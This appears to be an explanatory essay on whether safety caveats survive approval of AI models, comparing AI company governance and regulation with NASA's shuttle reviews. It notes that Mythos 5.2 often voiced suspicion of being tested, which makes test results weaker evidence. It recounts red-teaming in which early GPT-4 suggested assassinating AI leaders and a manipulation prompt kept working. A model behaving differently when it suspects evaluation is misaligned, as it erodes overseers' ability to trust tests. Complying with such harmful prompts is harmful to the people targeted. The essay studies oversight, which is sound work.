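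Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What regulators receive

The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, which all three companies have signed, sets out one way to comply. Under the code, a company gives the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the European market, or slightly later in some cases. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its justification. It must also include any available reports from independent evaluators.

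The AI Office receives this report in full, except what national security law requires the company to remove. The public may get only a summary. The rule about foreseeable conditions would have been useful in 1961, when the Joint Chiefs' rating depended on surprise and on a landing site that Kennedy later changed.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act relies more on summaries. By the time a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. A developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but must describe the redactions and keep the original text for five years.

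The law requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish under it. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) introduced a similar compliance document in May and kept the Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond the law. Regulators can probably enforce promises in these compliance documents more easily than those that appear only in the voluntary policies. Anthropic's board can change the company's policy after consulting the trust.

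### Employees who disagree

Most of Anthropic's protections for internal critics are in its voluntary policy. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board hears about all such reports every quarter, and promptly about any that Anthropic confirms and that involve a material safety risk. The company also promises to protect staff who make reports from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. Anthropic (2026) added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

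These channels are for breaches of the policy. The policy has no equivalent of NASA's formal dissent, so an engineer who thinks Anthropic followed every rule but misjudged CB-2 would have to rely on the internal feedback that goes to the approvers.

Employees can object only to an assessment they have seen. Anthropic shares each complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Before July 2026, it had promised the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, who now receive a minimally redacted one. The company explained that, as it grew, some information was too sensitive to share so widely. The change may be sensible security, but fewer people can now notice that a caveat is missing.

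California's law prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks for reporting a substantial danger, whether to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Employees outside these roles have less protection under it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

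### Compared with a shuttle review

NASA's shuttle assessments passed through four levels, with several boards at the Marshall center alone. Anthropic's experts send their assessments directly to the two people who decide, while OpenAI's go through an advisory group first. If a caveat had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each transfer, an illustrative figure, it would reach the decision-makers 80 per cent of the time at Anthropic, 64 per cent at OpenAI and 51 per cent in the shuttle program. But the companies' published procedures don't cover any steps there may be between the person who runs a test and the person who drafts the summary.

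The time available is harder to compare. After flight 51-C, the seal assessment went from Marshall's booster board to Level I in 13 days, through four meetings. Anthropic's policy sets no minimum time for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to study a Risk Report. Its system cards for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 appeared 69 days apart, so Anthropic had about ten weeks to finish and test the new model and decide whether to release it, unless some of that work began earlier.

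## Have qualifications been lost in the approval of AI models?

Investigators of the Challenger accident had charts from several levels of review for the same launch. Nobody outside the AI companies has comparable records for a model. The public evidence consists of testimony about a few episodes at OpenAI, one tester's account of talking to a director, and the documents that companies publish when they release a model. The best-supported episodes concern safety reviews that someone skipped or allegedly misreported. There is much less evidence of caveats weakening as assessments passed from one level to the next.

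OpenAI features so heavily because of two events. In November 2023 its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now has a rival AI company, later sued OpenAI. Former directors and executives testified under oath in the trial in spring 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have had no comparable trial, so the lack of similar stories about them is weak evidence that their approvals work better.

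### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and its investor Microsoft set up a joint review process in 2021, which Microsoft described in a policy document for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. If a model passed agreed capability thresholds, a joint Deployment Safety Board reviewed it before its first release or use in a product. Staff prepared detailed papers for the review on the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. OpenAI's directors, a separate body, depended largely on executives to tell them what the safety board had decided.

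In December 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Helen Toner, a director and AI policy expert, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this episode from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders. The enhancements were "somewhat controversial", so a director had good reason to want the safety board's view of each one. Toner's account is unlikely to rest on a faulty memory of a meeting, because she checked Altman's statement against documents.

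Microsoft also tested a version of GPT-4 through its Bing search engine in India before the safety board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly capable AI, described the test in court. She did not think this model presented a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set "strong precedents" for more powerful ones.

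Tasha McCauley, another director, found out about the test by chance. As she left a meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes this account from an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker.

It is less clear how much Altman was to blame. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing* reports that Microsoft ran the test without clearance and against OpenAI's advice, and that OpenAI's leadership did not hear of it at the time. If so, Microsoft skipped the review, and Altman could have learned of the test late. But an OpenAI employee knew about it by the time of McCauley's meeting, so the information had reached the company but not its directors.

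Microsoft's own statements were also incomplete. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* reports the company's 2023 statement that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may be accurate about 2020, but it omits a later test that used GPT-4. According to Madhyamam, a Microsoft spokesperson told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

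Microsoft's document for the summit named GPT-4 as a model that had gone through the joint review. This was true, since the safety board did review GPT-4, but the document's description of the board did not mention the Indian test. A British official who read it alongside the rule about reviewing models "in advance of their first release" would have assumed that nobody had used GPT-4 on the public before the review.

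Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, described a dispute over another model in a video deposition that the court heard on 6 May 2026. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Altman had told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the safety board. She answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth.

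Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel. She testified that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing". As a precaution, she had the safety board review the model anyway. Her testimony is good evidence that the two men gave her different accounts, but weaker evidence of why they differed. Altman could have lied or mistaken a lawyer's tentative remark for a ruling.

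### Altman's replies

Altman answered the accusations of dishonesty in general terms. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer pressed him on whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so", according to DW. He also told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (MEXC's *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI’s future on the line* (2026)). The last statement denies intent but leaves open whether the directors received wrong information.

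OpenAI gave no comment when Fortune asked about Toner's accusations (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The jury in Musk's lawsuit sided with OpenAI, and he plans to appeal (KTVU, 2026, *Live updates*). But the lawsuit was about OpenAI becoming a for-profit company, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told Murati or the directors.

Most of the witnesses had reasons to be critical of Altman. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss him, Campbell left after OpenAI disbanded her team, and Murati now runs a competing company. Murati's testimony is harder to dismiss as a rival's attack because some of it favoured Altman. She called her criticism "completely management related" and had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Harrison Dupré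 (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, reports that when a lawyer asked if Altman had been candid with her by late 2023, Murati paused for a long time, then said "not always".

The Indian test is the best supported of these episodes, because Campbell described it under oath and Microsoft has confirmed that it used GPT-4. Murati's account is also sworn, but it gives only her side of two conversations. The episode of the three enhancements depends on insiders' accounts of a document check, although Toner made a similar complaint in a 2024 interview quoted in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She accused Altman of repeatedly giving the directors "inaccurate information" about the company's few formal safety processes.

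These episodes may not have been why Altman lost his job. In notes on an interview recorded that November, 80,000 Hours observed that practically every party denied the dispute was about a specific disagreement over safety.

### A missing approval is different from a missing caveat

At TSB, a supplier's expectation that it would be ready became a statement that it was ready. Someone could have traced the wording back from the board's papers to the supplier's letter and seen where the doubts were left out. Two of the three GPT-4 enhancements had no approval to trace, so a careful summary of the safety board's decisions could not have described them as approved. A form with separate boxes for the grade and its caveats would not have helped if Altman had told the directors that all three had passed.

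Direct access to the source helped. Toner asked for the safety board's documents and Murati asked the lawyer, and each found that Altman's account did not match. Neither check required technical knowledge of the model. The Indian test was harder to discover this way because a director would first have had to know that Microsoft was running it. The directors apparently had no list of the deployments that needed approval, since McCauley learned about this one from an employee.

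Two other disputes at OpenAI come closer to showing information being distorted as it moves up the hierarchy, though neither was about releasing a model. In early 2024, Altman told staff that safety teams had been "looped in" on a plan for a chip company. Jan Leike, who helped lead one of OpenAI's safety teams, sent a message urging him not to falsely suggest that the effort had been approved, according to the New Yorker passages in Mowshowitz. "Looped in" can mean only that someone received an e-mail, but a listener could easily take it as an endorsement.

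The other dispute was about how the director Holden Karnofsky voted on OpenAI's conversion to a "capped profit" company. Notes from the time show him voting against it. A lawyer for the directors warned that his dissent might be "a flag to investigate further", and the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI produced the minutes and replied that several employees remember him abstaining. If the notes are right, his dissent was left out at the last step, and anyone who relied on the minutes would not have known about it.

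### What one director knew about GPT-4

The nearest thing to evidence that test results failed to reach OpenAI's directors is a tester's account, Nathan Labenz's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* Labenz writes that he got access to GPT-4 as a customer in August 2022. He then joined the "red team", outsiders who tried to make the model do harmful things, and worked on it unpaid for two months, about 80 hours a week.

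The early version that Labenz tested would try to satisfy any request. When he played the part of an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI later gave the testers a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but this version still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible.

Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch because he expected GPT-4 to do far more good than harm. He added that the company did not have the model "anywhere close to under control", and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release without better safety methods. Someone who asked only whether the testers supported a launch would have counted him as a yes and missed his serious caveat about control. When he asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for releasing GPT-4, staff would not tell him.

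He then spoke to one of OpenAI's directors. She had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was strong. She had not used it but was confident that she could get access. Labenz describes her as "largely in the dark", and by his account she knew little about what testers could make the model do.

OpenAI removed Labenz from the red team after another tester told staff about his conversations. The company said it removed him for talking to people outside OpenAI, and he had consulted friends in AI safety research. When the director looked into his concerns, OpenAI's staff told her he was not to be trusted. She thanked him and told him she would pursue the matter inside the company.

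The director was right to check, but she asked the people whose work Labenz had criticised. They told her about him, which gave her no independent information about the model. Toner and Murati learned more from their checks because they went to the documents and the lawyer that Altman's statements were supposed to be based on. The director could have asked for the red team's reports or typed a few of Labenz's requests into GPT-4 herself.

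This is one man's account of private conversations, published about a year later, and it concerns one director. It also describes the autumn of 2022, months before GPT-4 launched in March 2023. OpenAI may have briefed the directors fully in between, so Labenz's account does not establish what they knew by the launch. It is reasonable to give a director an early demonstration without test results when the director does not yet have a decision to make.

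Some of the missing knowledge may not have existed at lower levels either. Labenz thought that OpenAI's own staff were unsure what they had built, because most of them did not yet use AI intensively. He considered only half of the red team's roughly 30 members engaged, and most had little skill in getting the best from a model. Even a perfect summary of their reports would probably have understated what GPT-4 could do. Toner made a related point in court, where she compared building AI models to alchemy and described the methods of OpenAI's safety board as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

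Labenz became more positive a few weeks after his removal, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. He approved of testing the safety controls on a weaker model first, and found them much more effective than those the red team had seen. But one of his prompts, which had the model act as a "social hacker" and manipulate a target, worked on every version of GPT-4 until OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. His warning about control therefore still partly applied to the model that OpenAI sold to the public.

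### A scorecard and little time

By 2024 OpenAI had set up its Safety Advisory Group, which received a scorecard of risks. The Sun Journal reported that before the launch of GPT-4o that May, staff warned the group that it would have limited time to analyse the test results. Staff had rehearsed the tests for weeks and scheduled evaluators in several cities so that they could start as soon as the model was finished. If the tests found anything alarming, the company planned to launch an earlier version that staff had already tested.

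A scorecard is a heavily condensed report, and a group with little time is less likely to ask about the evidence behind a score. This does not show that the group missed a caveat about GPT-4o. Because there was a fallback version, a bad result would not necessarily have cancelled the launch, so staff also had less reason to play one down. OpenAI committed to allowing more time in future.

### What the published documents can show

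AI companies do not normally publish the drafts and memos behind a safety judgement, so outsiders can compare only the last steps, for example by checking a system card's conclusion against its detailed results. If a caveat was lost between the tester's notes and the first complete draft, outsiders could not tell from the published texts.

Some limits survive in plain words in the published version. In the overview of its *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI described custom fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and image processing as "explicitly out of scope". A customer who planned to fine-tune the model could see that the card's analysis did not cover this. OpenAI also analysed the early version of GPT-4 alongside one with more safety training, so the public eventually had a written account of the kind of model that Labenz's director had seen only in a demonstration.

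Anthropic and OpenAI handled qualifications differently in two judgements from 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave a detailed estimate of how much AI had sped up its research, but its verdict on the threshold kept only the word "uncertain", which does not show how large the doubt was. The word would be just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.3 instead of 1.88, much further below the threshold of two.

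When OpenAI confirmed Astra's "Critical" grade for cybersecurity, it dropped the "might" from its earlier announcement, but new tests justified the firmer wording. A reader who compared the two texts without knowing about the tests could mistake this for what happened in the Iraq white paper, where officials stated judgements as facts without having learned anything new. The change also strengthened the warning, whereas most of the losses at NASA weakened warnings.

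Outsiders have seen an unpublished version of a 2026 judgement only once, when METR read Anthropic's private Risk Report. That version included an admission, missing from the public text, that the company might have exceeded the factor of two. This is the strongest documentary evidence that a specific caveat about an AI model's risks disappeared between versions. Anthropic's decision-makers still had the caveat because they had the private text, but the public lost it, as it did with the Iraq estimate.

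An outside tester's result can be just as easy to oversimplify. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most capable model in the world on *individual* cybersecurity tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The model seemed similar to Anthropic's Mythos, or slightly worse, at carrying out a whole cyberattack. A summary that called GPT-5.5 "the most capable model at cybersecurity" would wrongly imply that it also led on whole attacks, the measure that probably matters more to a bank or a power company.

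### Warnings that got through

The same two models are also evidence that serious warnings can reach the people who decide. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic kept Mythos from general release in April and worked with leading cybersecurity companies to fix the thousands of previously unknown software flaws the model had found. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public but trained it to refuse worrying requests, except from users it had vetted. Both companies knew their models could help with attacks, and they made different decisions about similar risks. If criminals had got past GPT-5.5's safeguards, the main question would have been whether OpenAI had accepted too much risk, since the danger was public knowledge.

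OpenAI's pause in research related to Astra is another example. Such delays are good evidence that a major warning reached the decision-makers. They are weaker evidence about small caveats, such as an unfinished test. A small caveat may never become a reason to stop a release, so its loss leaves no visible trace. Companies also have more reason to announce a delay than an approval in which someone left out a doubt.

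The published caveats are evidence against a general habit of hiding doubt. Anthropic stated its uncertainty about biological weapons next to the grade, and METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's wording on the pace of research. NASA's managers in 1985 had no outside reviewer who could publish a different interpretation of their charts before the next launch. But METR's review also came too late for Anthropic's next release.
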